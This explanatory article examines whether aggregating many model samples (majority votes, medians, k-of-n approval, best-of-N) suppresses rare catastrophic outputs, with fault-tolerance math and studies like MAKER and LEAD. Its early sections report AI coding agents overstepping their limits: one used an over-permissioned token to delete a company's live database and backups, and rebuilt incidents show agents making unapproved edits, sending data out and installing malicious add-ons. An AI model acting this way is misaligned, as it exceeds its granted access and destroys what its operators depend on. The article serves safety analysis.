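# Can aggregating many model samples suppress rare catastrophic outputs?

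## What does it mean to suppress a rare catastrophic output by sampling many times?

Language models and many robot controllers work partly at random, so the same input can produce different outputs. Each output drawn for a given input is called a sample. A model can be safe in nearly all its samples and still produce, once in a thousand or a million, a catastrophic output, meaning an answer or action so harmful that even a very low rate of it matters. One remedy is to draw several samples, from one model or from several, and act only on the result of combining them with a fixed procedure, such as taking the majority answer. This procedure, called an aggregation rule, is meant to discard the rare catastrophic sample along with other occasional errors.

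Deleting a company's database is a good example of a catastrophic output because it has happened. In April 2026, a coding agent (a language model that runs commands on a computer by itself) ran into a credentials problem while working for the rental-software company PocketOS. It found an access token in an unrelated file, with far too many permissions, and deleted the storage volume that held the company's live database and backups. According to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), the outage lasted 30 hours and the company lost significant data. Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026), in *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, add that the hosting provider recovered the data from its own backups.

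Nobody knows how often that agent would have done the same on a second run. Suppose an agent issues a deleting command once in a thousand runs. Its operator could sample three proposals and execute only a command that at least two of them share. If each proposal goes wrong independently, two or more go wrong together about three times in a million. With five proposals and a threshold of three, the figure is about one in a hundred million. These reductions take three to five times the computation, and they depend on the errors being independent. The agent could have the same failure rate because one task in a thousand contains a misleading configuration file, and it deletes the database nearly every time it meets that file. On that task, all three proposals would probably agree on the deletion, and the vote would let it through.

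The idea comes from fault-tolerant computing. In 1956 John von Neumann showed how to build a reliable machine from unreliable parts by running each computation in several copies and correcting errors by majority vote. Engineers later triplicated the logic of the Saturn V rocket's guidance computer and the flight computers of the Boeing 777. Voting works well against broken parts because they tend to break at different times. Since every copy shares the same design mistakes, some engineers also had separate teams write several versions of the same software.

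### Why the same input gives different outputs

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a score z_i for every possible token i, and the sampling program turns the scores into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

It then draws one token at random. Raising the temperature T flattens the probabilities, and as T approaches 0, the probability of the highest-scoring token approaches 1. This limit is called greedy sampling. Each token depends on the ones before it, so one improbable word near the start can make the whole answer or plan unusual.

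Even temperature 0 does not guarantee identical outputs. Thinking Machines Lab, in a post that Willison (2025) quotes, traced most of the remaining variation to server load. Servers process requests in batches, and the batch size changes with traffic, which slightly alters the arithmetic. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a mode of SGLang, a program for running language models on servers, that removes this variation and lets each request carry a seed that makes its output repeatable even above temperature 0. In that mode, three identical requests with the same seed return the same output, so a vote among them cannot filter out a catastrophic one.

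Many robot controllers instead start with a vector of random numbers and refine it, step by step, into a movement. When the refinement is deterministic, as it usually is, this starting noise is the controller's only source of randomness (Patil, Biza and colleagues, 2026, *You've Got a Golden Ticket*).

### Bad draws and bad inputs

The per-input failure rate, p(x), is the share of samples that fail on a particular input x. The overall failure rate is the average of p(x) over all the inputs a model receives. An overall rate of one in a thousand could mean that p(x) is 0.001 on every input, so each failure is a bad draw on an ordinary input. It could also mean that p(x) is 1 on a thousandth of inputs and 0 on the rest, so each failure comes from a bad input. Distinguishing these cases requires sampling the same input repeatedly, because taking one sample per input gives the same expected failure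 rate in both. AI alignment researchers call reducing bad draws "reliability amplification" and making bad inputs harder to find "security amplification".

In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) rebuilt 96 reported agent incidents offline, each with the original kind of task and the hazard blamed in the report, and wrote code to check afterwards whether harm had occurred. They then ran fifteen of the rebuilds at least 30 times each on one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6-luna, with the same input each time. Seven of the fifteen ended in harm in 27 or more of 30 runs, five never did, and three fell in between. The table shows six of the fifteen. Its last column gives the calculated probability that at least two out of three runs would cause harm, assuming the runs are independent.

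| Rebuilt incident | Harmful runs | Harm rate, one run | Harm rate, majority of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit agent deletes a live database | 0 of 60 | 0% | 0% |
| Wiki edits without approval | 12 of 30 | 40% | 35% |
| Account balances sent out of a workspace | 20 of 30 | 67% | 74% |
| Restricted statistics portal read | 21 of 30 | 70% | 78% |
| Malicious add-on installed | 28 of 30 | 93% | 99% |
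| Cleanup script reaches the home directory | 30 of 30 | 100% | 100% |

Voting hardly helps at 40%, and above one half it makes matters worse, because the harmful action is then the majority view.

Whether an input is bad depends on the model. GPT-5.6-luna never deleted the database in the Replit rebuild, but the five models Wang and colleagues tested deleted it in about half of their sessions overall. The situation still mattered far more than the model. Differences between rebuilt incidents explained 75% of the variation in harm rates, while differences between models explained 2%.

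In a second experiment, closer to a majority vote, Wang and colleagues took 208 harmful sessions, rewound each to its first harmful step, and had the same model choose that step five more times. In at least 160 sessions, the model repeated the harmful choice three or more times, so a majority vote would have selected it. Only 14 were rare slips that the model mostly did not repeat.

These numbers don't measure how often bad draws occur in everyday use. The researchers built every scenario around a known hazard and mostly ran it three times per model. This design finds bad inputs but would nearly always miss a failure that occurs once in a thousand runs. Even 0 harmful runs out of 60 is compatible with a true rate of several percent. Rewinding to the harmful step also keeps whatever an unlucky earlier draw had added to the session. The experiments do establish that many accidents of the kind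 that reach the news would still have happened if copies of the same model had voted on what to do.

*Unlocking Hidden Skills of Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) describes a bad input for a robot controller. All 64 random starting vectors produced movements that ended about 6 cm from the target, so their median also missed the 2 cm threshold for success. A deliberate search over starting vectors found one that worked, which shows that the controller could produce the right movement. But the vectors found by such searches had a median length of 37.7, compared with 17.9 for random draws, and random sampling almost never produces vectors that long.

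Most inputs need not sit at either extreme, and a small change in wording can greatly change the chance of a harmful answer. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had a model reword harmful requests in 25 ways each, with no attempt at trickery. For a question about how best to spread xenophobic attitudes, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, was about one in eight million. Under the worst rewording, it was 28%. They estimated the low figure by sampling from a deliberately unsafe version of the model and reweighting the results, which avoids having to draw millions of answers. Taking the majority of three answers would make a harmful result almost impossible for the original question, but would only lower the chance for the reworded one to about 19%.

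### What each aggregation rule does to a bad sample

A majority vote outputs the answer that more than half the samples give. With five samples, a bad answer wins only if at least three samples give it. If no answer has a majority, the rule needs a fallback. A plurality vote outputs the most common answer, however small its share, so two matching bad samples can beat three good ones that all differ. Plurality voting over one language model's final answers to one question is called self-consistency.

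Voting requires answers that match exactly, which numbers and movements seldom do. For numbers, an alternative is the median, which is the middle value when they are sorted. If five samples propose drug doses of 5, 5, 5, 6 and 500 milligrams, their mean is about 104 and their median is 5. As long as fewer than half the samples are bad, the median stays within the range of the good ones. For things with no natural order, such as paths or text, the equivalent is the medoid, the sample with the smallest total distance to all the others. The medoid is always something the model produced, while an average may not be. If half the samples steer left around an obstacle and half steer right, the average drives into it. A lone bad sample is usually far from the rest, so it isn't chosen. This depends on the distance measure, though, because two delete commands that differ by one character are close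 together as text, even though one of them may erase a disk.

Under a k-of-n approval rule, the system takes a proposed action only if at least k of n samples approve it. If approval must be unanimous (k = n), one correct rejection is enough to block a disaster, and if each sample wrongly approves with independent probability p, all n do so with probability pⁿ. However, one mistaken rejection also blocks a good action. Any vote can also allow abstention, where the system returns no output if the samples do not agree enough. Many bad draws then lead to no output or a referral to a human, which is an improvement only where doing nothing is safe. On a bad input the samples agree, so the system does not abstain.

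Choosing the highest-scoring of N samples, or best-of-N, works on a different principle. A scorer, often another model, rates each sample, and the system outputs the top one without regard to how many others resemble it. A bad sample therefore has to appear only once, provided that it fools the scorer. If samples fail independently at rate p, the chance that at least one of the N is bad is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

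which is close to Np when Np is small. Let s be the chance that a bad sample, once present, gets the top score. The risk of a bad output is then roughly sNp, and this is lower than the single-sample risk p only if s is below 1/N. A scorer that picks blindly has s = 1/N and changes nothing. One that finds the bad sample attractive half the time, with p = 0.001 and N = 100, raises the risk from 0.1% to nearly 5%. Best-of-N can still be the safer choice when the scorer is a good verifier, a check that reliably catches the harmful output however often it appears. With a scorer that rewards only speed or persuasiveness, extra samples are extra chances for a disaster to win.

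### Why better accuracy does not establish lower tail risk

Most tests of voting measure average accuracy, but two models that match on a standard test can differ in tail risk, the probability of rare and very harmful outputs. Angell and colleagues gave 313 harmful requests to five small open models, taking one greedy answer and then 10,000 random samples per request. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each gave a harmful greedy answer to 1.6% of the requests. Over 10,000 samples, Llama gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of the requests and Qwen to 63.9%. Phi-4's greedy rate was only slightly lower, at 1.0%, but its rate over 10,000 samples was much lower, at 27.1%.

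Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, give useful measures for this. They call the per-input failure rate the "elicitation probability" of a query. The worst-query risk is the largest such probability among the n queries a system receives, and the aggregate risk is the chance of at least one failure when each query gets one sample:

1 − (1 − p(x₁)) × (1 − p(x₂)) × … × (1 − p(xₙ))

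If each of a thousand queries fails one time in a thousand, the aggregate risk, meaning the chance of at least one failure, is 63%, although no single query looks dangerous. Taking the majority of three independent samples for each query cuts this risk to about 0.3%. If instead 999 queries are perfectly safe and one fails 63% of the time, the aggregate risk is still 63%, but the same vote raises it to about 69%.

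Aggregation can improve accuracy while making catastrophic outputs more likely. Suppose that on 998 of every 1,000 tasks, an agent succeeds 80% of the time and otherwise makes a harmless mistake, while on the other two tasks it deletes the database 95% of the time. Taking the majority of three independent runs raises the success rate on the ordinary tasks to about 90%, but it also raises the deletion rate on the other two to 99%.

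## How fast does the failure rate fall when samples fail independently?

Two samples from one model on the same input fail independently, or very nearly independently, because only the random numbers used for sampling differ between them. Voting is therefore simplest to analyze one input at a time. Let ε be the model's failure rate on a given input. As the number of votes grows, the failure rate of a majority vote falls exponentially if ε is below one half and rises towards 1 if ε is above one half.

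### From three votes to n votes

A majority of three fails if two samples fail or all three do. There are three ways to choose the two that fail, each with probability ε²(1 − ε), and all three fail with probability ε³. The vote therefore fails with probability

3ε²(1 − ε) + ε³ = 3ε² − 2ε³

At ε = 1% this is 0.000298, or about 3 in 10,000. The figure is exact for yes-or-no questions, where all failing samples give the same wrong answer. On other questions, two failing samples may give different wrong answers and leave no majority. If the system returns nothing in that case, a bad answer wins less often than the formula predicts.

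Lyons and Vanderkulk (1962), in *The Use of Triple-Modular Redundancy to Improve Computer Reliability*, derived the same formula for computers built from triplicated modules. They wrote the reliability of the vote as 3R² − 2R³, where R = 1 − ε is the reliability of each module, and pointed out that this curve is flat at R = 1. Halving the failure rate of nearly perfect modules therefore cuts the failure rate of the vote to a quarter. They concluded that redundancy greatly improves modules that are already reliable and does little for poor ones.

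With an odd number n of votes, the majority fails when at least (n + 1)/2 samples fail:

F(n) = Σ C(n, j) εʲ (1 − ε)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed over j from (n + 1)/2 to n

C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose which j of the n samples fail. With five votes, the largest term is 10ε³(1 − ε)², and at ε = 1% the whole sum is 0.00000985, or about 1 in 100,000. When ε is small, the failure rate is roughly proportional to ε² with three votes, ε³ with five and ε⁴ with seven.

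| Share of samples that fail | Majority of 3 fails | Majority of 5 fails | Majority of 7 fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.03% | 0.001% | 0.00003% |
| 10% | 2.8% | 0.86% | 0.27% |
| 40% | 35.2% | 31.7% | 29.0% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 64.8% | 68.3% | 71.0% |

To see that the decline is exponential, take any particular sequence of n results in which the majority failed. When ε is below one half, each failure is less likely than a success, so this sequence is less likely than one with an even split would be, and its probability is at most (ε(1 − ε))^(n/2). There are only 2ⁿ possible sequences, so

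F(n) ≤ 2ⁿ (ε(1 − ε))^(n/2) = (4ε(1 − ε))^(n/2)

This bound is loose, giving 3 in 10,000 for five votes at ε = 1%, about thirty times the true figure. But it has the right long-run rate, because each extra pair of votes multiplies the failure rate by roughly 4ε(1 − ε). At ε = 1% that factor is about 0.04, so two more votes make failure at least 25 times rarer, and eleven votes bring it below one in a billion. At ε = 40% the factor is 0.96, and the same target takes nearly 900 votes. In both cases the number of votes needed grows only with the logarithm of 1/δ, where δ is the target failure rate. The same sum bounds the risk that a median falls outside the range of the good samples.

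The samples may also come from different models with different failure rates. If three models fail independently with probabilities a, b and c, their majority fails with probability ab + ac + bc − 2abc. If one model fails 1% of the time and the other two each fail 10% of the time, the majority fails about 1.2% of the time. The best model would do slightly better alone, because the other two can outvote it. If the other two each fail 5% of the time instead, the majority fails about 0.35% of the time, which is lower than the best model's 1%.

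### Why the failure rate must be below one half

Subtracting the failure rate of one sample from that of three votes gives

(3ε² − 2ε³) − ε = −ε(1 − ε)(1 − 2ε)

This difference is negative when ε is below one half, so voting helps. It is zero at one half and positive above it.

The same threshold holds for any number of votes. Adding two votes to an odd number of votes can change the result only if the margin was one vote. If failures lead by one, two good samples change the result to a success, and if successes lead by one, two bad samples change it to a failure. Multiplying out the probabilities shows that the first change is (1 − ε)/ε times as likely as the second. This ratio is above 1 exactly when ε is below one half, so each extra pair of votes lowers the failure rate when ε is below one half and raises it when ε is above one half.

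The French mathematician Condorcet published this result for human voters in 1785. His jury theorem, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* states it, concerns a choice between two options, one of which is correct. If the voters are right independently of each other, each with the same probability above one half, then the probability that the majority is right increases with the (odd) number of voters and converges to 1. This follows from the law of large numbers, because the share of correct votes approaches the probability that one voter is correct as the group grows, and so eventually stays above one half. If each voter's probability of being correct is below one half, the probability that the majority is wrong converges to 1 for the same reason.

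A judge's "probability of being right" can be an average over all trials or the probability given the evidence in a particular trial, and the difference matters a great deal. A judge who is right in most trials may still be wrong in most of those where the witnesses are convincing liars. Judges who hear the same witnesses also tend to be wrong together, so their votes are not independent across trials. Conditioning on the evidence removes this dependence, but the theorem then requires each judge to be right more than half the time given that particular evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as a fundamental tension, because holding more facts fixed makes independence more plausible but makes it less plausible that the voters are competent in every case.

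Repeated samples from one model on a fixed input are independent almost by construction, so whether majority voting helps depends on how often the model is right on that input. Condorcet's condition holds only if more than half of the samples there are right, which a model with 99% accuracy across all inputs can still fail to meet on some of them. Samples therefore tend to fail together on the same inputs, and this correlation limits what voting achieves on average.

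### Majority, unanimity and the thresholds between them

A rule that requires k of n samples to approve an action can let a catastrophic action through or refuse a good one. Let a be the chance that one sample approves a given catastrophic action, and b the chance that one sample rejects a given good action. For small a, the catastrophic action goes ahead with probability of about C(n, k)aᵏ. The good action is refused if at least n − k + 1 samples reject it, which for small b has a probability roughly proportional to bⁿ⁻ᵏ⁺¹. The two exponents add up to n + 1, so raising k by one makes catastrophes rarer by increasing the exponent of a by one, but makes needless refusals more common by reducing the exponent of b by one.

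The table gives the exact figures for five samples when a is 1% and b is 5%.

| Rule | Catastrophic action approved | Good action refused |
|---|---|---|
| One sample decides | 1% | 5% |
| 1 of 5 must approve | 4.9% | 0.00003% |
| 2 of 5 | 0.098% | 0.003% |
| 3 of 5 (majority) | 0.001% | 0.12% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.000005% | 2.3% |
| 5 of 5 (unanimity) | 0.00000001% | 22.6% |

Suppose an agent proposes a million actions and 100 of them are catastrophic. A single sample would approve about one of the 100 and refuse about 50,000 good actions. A majority of five would approve a catastrophic action in only about one of every thousand such batches, and would refuse about 1,200 good actions. Requiring unanimity would make a catastrophe rarer still, but it would mean refusing about 226,000 good actions. If every catastrophic action really had a 1% chance of approval by each sample, the added safety would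 hardly ever justify refusing that many good actions.

A high threshold is useful because a may be much larger on some inputs. If 60% of samples approve a catastrophic action, a majority of five approves it 68% of the time, a four-of-five rule 34% and a unanimous rule 8%. When an operator adds samples and keeps the required share k/n fixed, the risk eventually falls if a is below that share. For a majority, a must be below one half, while under unanimity the risk is aⁿ, which falls for any a below 1. Needless refusals become rarer only if b is below 1 − k/n. This limit is zero under unanimity, so if samples ever reject good actions, adding more samples increases needless refusals. With b = 5%, a unanimous rule with twenty samples refuses 64% of good actions. Even unanimity gives limited protection when a is very high. If 95% of samples approve the catastrophic action, all five do so 77% of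 the time.

Adding samples can lower both error rates at once. When a is 1% and b is 5%, a five-of-seven rule approves a catastrophic action about twice in a billion cases and refuses 0.4% of good ones. Both rates are lower than under the four-of-five rule.

### Voting until one answer leads by k

Fixed-size votes waste samples on easy questions. If the first three of five samples agree, the other two cannot change the majority. An alternative is to keep sampling until one answer has k more votes than any other. This takes few samples when the model's answers are consistent and more when they vary.

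Let p be the share of samples that are correct on the input, so p = 1 − ε, and suppose that all the wrong samples agree on a single wrong answer, which is the worst case. Any sequence of votes that ends with the correct answer k ahead has a mirror image in which every vote is reversed and the wrong answer ends k ahead. The original contains k more correct votes than wrong ones, so it is (p/(1 − p))ᵏ times as likely as its mirror image. This ratio is the same for every such pair of sequences, however long they are. The odds that the correct answer wins are therefore (p/(1 − p))ᵏ to 1, which as a probability is

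1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

With p = 0.99 and k = 3, the wrong answer wins about once in a million votes. Each sample raises the correct answer's lead by 2p − 1 on average, so reaching a lead of k takes about k/(2p − 1) samples, or 3.06 here. A fixed vote among five samples uses more samples and fails almost ten times as often.

The rule is a form of the sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. Wald's test compares the probability of the data so far under two hypotheses, and stops once the ratio of the two probabilities is extreme enough. Here the hypotheses are that answer A is correct and that answer B is correct. Each vote for A multiplies the ratio by p/(1 − p), and each vote for B divides it by the same amount. Only the difference between the two counts matters, so a lead of 3 to 0 is as strong as a lead of 10 to 7. Among tests with the same error rates,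 Wald's needs the fewest observations on average.

A long task needs many votes to come out right in a row. If it has s steps and a single error ruins it, the chance of success is

(1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)⁻ˢ

When failure is unlikely, its probability is about s × ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ. To keep this below a target δ, the required lead is

k ≈ ln(s/δ) / ln(p/(1 − p))

The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, because each extra vote of lead multiplies the odds that a step is correct by a constant factor. At p = 0.99, one more vote allows 99 times as many steps with the same overall chance of success. A lead of four gives about a 99% chance of completing a million steps without an error, and a lead of seven gives about the same chance for a trillion steps.

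This works only if the system votes on each small step. Lyons and Vanderkulk considered a computer that had to run for as long as its mean time to failure, which gave it a 37% chance of finishing without a failure. Triplicating the whole machine would lower that chance to about 31%, because majority voting reduces reliability when each copy works less than half the time. Dividing it into 60 modules, and triplicating and voting on each one, would raise the chance to 95%. They also calculated that if each voting circuit works with a probability of 0.999, overall reliability peaks at 98.8% with about 1,000 modules, and dividing the machine further lowers it. Software that compares answers from a language model can likewise misread or mismatch them, and each comparison adds to the risk.

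### A million steps without an error

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) applied this calculation to the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for D disks takes 2ᴰ − 1 moves. In earlier experiments, language models attempting the puzzle in a single response usually succeeded with up to five or six disks and almost never with many more. Meyerson and colleagues used 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves.

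Their system, MAKER, made a separate call to the model for every vote on every move. Each prompt contained the rules, the previous move, the current position and a complete strategy. The strategy was to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the previous move had not involved it, and otherwise to make the only legal move that left it in place. The model had to return the next move and the resulting position, and MAKER passed the position that won the vote to the next step. Two samples counted as the same vote only if they matched exactly.

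Before the full run, the researchers estimated error rates for several models on a random selection of steps. They chose gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model that does not reason at length before answering, because it had the lowest projected cost of the commercial models. Its error rate was on the order of one in a thousand steps. At that rate, a run without voting would contain about a thousand errors and have practically no chance of being error-free. In two runs over the same 10,000 steps, the model never got the same step wrong both times.

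MAKER set k to 3, which gives a 99.9% chance of a perfect run at one error per thousand samples. It drew the first sample for each step at temperature 0 and the rest at 0.1. It completed all 1,048,575 moves without an error. Three votes settled most steps, and the number still undecided then shrank exponentially with each round, as the theory predicts. A simpler rule that accepts the first answer to reach three votes would also have produced a perfect solution.

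In addition to voting, MAKER discarded any response that was longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format and drew a new sample. Long responses often meant that the model had made an early mistake and was repeating itself. In one, the model misjudged which disks it could reach, found three supposedly legal moves where the strategy allowed only one, and kept reconsidering them until it reached the token limit. Beyond about 700 tokens, the error rate rose to around 10%. The format check also rejected any position that did not contain each of the 20 disks exactly once, so it caught some wrong answers as well as badly formatted ones.

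Discarding long or badly formatted responses barely changed the average error rate, because such responses were rare, but it had a much larger effect on repeated errors. Meyerson and colleagues counted the steps on which the first two votes were both wrong. If every step had the same error rate, they would have expected at most one or two such steps in the entire run. They found many more when they kept long responses, and especially when they used a program to repair bad formatting instead of rejecting it. Some steps evidently had a much higher error rate than the rest, and on those steps, discarding responses that showed these signs of confusion helped to remove wrong votes.

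At step 10,241, wrong answers passed the filter and nearly caused an error. The step needed 18 votes, far more than any other. The correct move was to put disk 2 on top of disk 13. In many samples, the model instead read the third peg's list of disks from the wrong end, took disk 14 to be on top, and moved disk 13 onto it. These samples contained the same wrong move but different resulting positions, with disk 13 at the start of the list in some and at the end in others. Because MAKER required exact matches, the wrong votes were split between two candidates, which made it easier for the correct answer to pull ahead. Further samples, drawn after the decision, confirmed that the correct answer was the most common one.

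A single step like this can add more risk than the other million combined. If the model were right in 60% of samples on one step and all the wrong samples agreed, requiring a lead of three votes would still select the wrong answer 23% of the time. All the ordinary steps together, at one error per thousand samples, add a risk of about 0.1%. MAKER succeeded in one run of one puzzle, which shows that a million correct steps in a row are possible but not how often a repeat would succeed.

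### Where more votes chose the same wrong answer

Voting on each step works well when errors are spread evenly over a task and badly when they are concentrated on a few steps. The same pattern holds for voting on separate queries. Lyons and Vanderkulk found an equivalent result for computers and advised engineers to divide a machine into modules of nearly equal reliability.

*LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) found a puzzle whose steps vary widely in difficulty. In Checkers Jumping, n red and n blue pieces stand on a row of 2n + 1 cells and must swap sides by sliding into the empty cell or jumping over a piece of the other colour. The solution takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves, which is 168 for n = 12, a tiny fraction of the number in MAKER's task. As in MAKER, the prompt contained the strategy, and a separate model call handled each step.

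On the Towers of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, OpenAI's o4-mini had an error rate of at most 8% on every step. On Checkers Jumping, its error rate was near zero on most steps, but for n = 12 and above it exceeded 50% on a few. The larger GPT-5.2 began to have such steps at n = 15. When Pushkin and Abbé added voting that required a lead of three votes, o4-mini's success rate rose from 14% to 76% at n = 11, but only from 0% to 16% at n = 12. They write that more votes do not help on the hard steps because the model keeps converging on the same wrong answer.

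If 40% of samples are correct and the rest agree on one wrong answer, the formula predicts that requiring a lead of three selects the correct answer 23% of the time, and requiring a lead of ten selects it less than 2% of the time. The larger lead also takes more samples and makes the wrong answer look better supported.

When the model made a mistake, it had usually chosen a valid move but written down the resulting board incorrectly. In o4-mini's worst steps, it omitted one piece from a long row of identical red pieces, so the board was one cell too short. GPT-5.2 tended to add an extra blue piece. Pushkin and Abbé doubt that discarding suspicious responses, as MAKER does, would reliably catch systematic errors of this kind, since the model may show no sign of confusion. But a simple program that counts the pieces should reject these faulty boards, just as MAKER's program rejected positions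 with a missing disk, and the correct samples could then win the vote.

Pushkin and Abbé's remedy, LEAD, changes the input. It first samples the next step several times and accepts the answer if all the samples agree. If they don't, it asks the model for the next eight steps at once, starting from both the current position and the one before it. It discards any response that contradicts the steps already taken and counts the remaining predictions for the current step as votes. On GPT-5.2's hardest step at n = 15, the model was right half the time when it started at that step, 74% of the time when it started one step earlier, and in all of its samples when it started two steps earlier. With LEAD, o4-mini's success rate rose to 56% at n = 12 and was 76% at n = 13. The extra votes helped because they came from inputs on which the model was usually right.

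At n = 17, GPT-5.2's n initial samples often agreed on a wrong answer on the hardest steps, and LEAD accepted it without further checks. Pushkin and Abbé raised the number of initial samples to 70, and the system then solved the puzzle in 80% of runs. As with unanimous approval, the chance that independent samples all make the same error is the chance for one sample raised to the power of the number of samples. If 90% of samples give the same wrong answer, 17 samples all agree on it 17% of the time, but 70 samples do so less than once in a thousand.

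Both puzzles came with a complete strategy, and the current position contained everything the model needed to know, but voting still did not work on Checkers Jumping. The Towers of Hanoi had further advantages. Its strategy allows exactly one right move at each step, so all correct samples vote for the same answer, whereas the strategy for Checkers Jumping sometimes allows several good moves. Each disk also has its own number, which makes a position easier to copy correctly and easier for a program to check. Most importantly, the correct answer was the most common one on every one of the million steps. A coding agent choosing its next command usually has many acceptable options and no known strategy, and its operator cannot tell in advance on which steps most of its samples will be wrong.

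## Why does voting stop helping when samples fail together?

Voting helps on some inputs and hurts on others, so its overall effect depends on how the failures are spread across inputs. An operator may know only the average failure rate, which is not enough to predict this effect. Two models that each fail on 1% of samples can have failure rates that differ a thousandfold after a vote over five samples.

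### Where repeated voting ends up

Let Fₙ(p) be the probability that a majority of n samples fails when each sample fails with probability p. On an input x with per-input failure rate p(x), the vote fails with probability Fₙ(p(x)). If x makes up a share q(x) of all the inputs the system receives, the overall failure rate of the vote is

Σ q(x) × Fₙ(p(x)), summed over all inputs x

As n grows, Fₙ(p) tends to 0 when p is below one half and to 1 when p is above it, so the overall failure rate tends to the share of inputs on which samples fail more than half the time. (Inputs on which they fail exactly half the time count for half.) *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) derived this limit for programs written by different people that vote on each output. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026)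 shows that with more than two possible answers and a plurality vote, the limit is the share of inputs on which the correct answer is not the most common one.

In every row of the table below, the average failure rate of a single sample is 1%.

| Where the failures fall | Majority of 5 fails | Majority of 101 fails | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every input fails on 1% of samples | 0.001% | practically 0 | 0 |
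| 2.5% of inputs fail on 40% of samples | 0.79% | 0.05% | 0 |
| 1.25% of inputs fail on 80% of samples | 1.18% | 1.25% | 1.25% |
| 1% of inputs fail on every sample | 1% | 1% | 1% |

In the third row, a majority of five samples fails on each bad input with probability 94%, so the overall failure rate is 94% of 1.25%, or 1.18%. In the last row, all samples for a given input agree, so voting changes nothing.

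Most systems probably have a mixture of such inputs, and then the best number of votes can be finite. Suppose that 98% of inputs fail on 10% of samples and the other 2% fail on 60%. A single sample fails 11% of the time. Five votes reduce this to 2.2% and eleven to 1.54%, mostly by correcting bad samples on the easier inputs. Beyond that, more votes have almost no failures left to correct on the easier inputs but keep increasing failures on the other 2%, so the overall rate rises towards 2%. Eckhardt and Lee constructed a similar example in which seven versions were best, and another in which voting helped at first but ended up worse than a single version.

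They also found that voting cannot raise the average failure rate if inputs that fail 40% of the time are at least as common as inputs that fail 60% of the time, and likewise for 10% and 90% and every other pair of rates that adds up to 100%. This is because, for any number of votes, voting lowers the failure rate on the input with the lower rate by exactly as much as it raises it on the input with the higher rate. But this condition treats all failures as equally bad, so it does not rule out cases like the earlier one, in which voting improved an agent's accuracy but made it delete the database more often.

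Varying difficulty weakens voting even when no input has a failure rate near one half. In another of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, about 99% of inputs never cause a failure and the rest cause one between 1% and 10% of the time, for an average of 2 in 10,000. Taking a majority of five votes reduces that average by a factor of about 100. If every input failed at the average rate, five votes would reduce it by a factor of more than 100,000, to below one failure in a billion. With the varying rates, getting below one in a billion takes seventeen votes. The hardest inputs account for the difference, because a majority of five is nearly 900 times as likely to fail at a per-input rate of 10% as at 1%.

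### How many independent votes are correlated votes worth?

Samples therefore have correlated errors across inputs, which means they fail on the same inputs more often than independent samples would. A common measure of the loss is the effective number of votes, which is the number of independent votes that would carry as much information as the correlated ones.

Let Xᵢ be 1 if sample i fails and 0 if it succeeds, and let p̄ be the average failure rate. Each Xᵢ has variance p̄(1 − p̄). If every pair of samples has correlation ρ, each pair has covariance ρp̄(1 − p̄). The share of samples that fail is the sum of the Xᵢ divided by n. Its variance contains n variances and n(n − 1) covariances, all divided by n²:

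[n p̄(1 − p̄) + n(n − 1) ρ p̄(1 − p̄)] / n² = p̄(1 − p̄) × [1 + (n − 1)ρ] / n

With m independent votes, the variance would be p̄(1 − p̄)/m. Setting the two equal gives

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

As the number of votes n grows, the effective number of independent votes m approaches 1/ρ but never exceeds it, where ρ is the correlation between votes. At a correlation of 0.1, ten votes are equivalent to 5.3 independent ones, a hundred to 9.2, and the limit is ten. At a correlation of 0.5, the limit is two.

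For samples from a single model, ρ depends only on how much difficulty varies. Two samples both fail on input x with probability p(x)², so their covariance across inputs is the average of p(x)² minus p̄². This is the variance of p(x), and therefore

ρ = Var(p(x)) / (p̄(1 − p̄))

Fortuna and Bertalanič use this relation to bound what voting can achieve on yes-or-no questions. On an input with failure rate p, unlimited voting moves the rate to 0 or 1, whichever is nearer. That is a change of at most 2p(1 − p). The average of p(x)(1 − p(x)) over all inputs is p̄(1 − p̄)(1 − ρ), so unlimited voting can change the overall failure rate by no more than

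2 p̄(1 − p̄)(1 − ρ)

If the average failure rate is 1% and the correlation ρ between sample failures is 0.8, voting can lower the rate to about 0.6% at best, and could raise it to about 1.4%.

The effective number of votes describes how precisely a group of votes estimates an average, but it is a poor guide to tail risk. In the third row of the table, ρ is about 0.80 and five votes are equivalent to 1.2 independent ones, yet the failure rate is higher than with a single sample. In the second row, ρ is about 0.39, so no number of votes is equivalent to more than about 2.5 independent ones, but enough votes still remove the failures almost completely.

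Two models can even have the same average failure rate and the same correlation but respond to voting quite differently. Suppose a model always fails on 0.4% of inputs and fails on 0.6% of samples for the rest. Its average failure rate and correlation almost match those of the model in the second row. With five votes, it fails 0.4% of the time, compared with 0.79% for the second-row model. With 101 votes, it still fails 0.4% of the time, while the second-row model fails only 0.05% of the time. Eckhardt and Lee had already questioned whether a single correlation coefficient could capture such differences.

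### Why pairwise correlation does not show how often all fail

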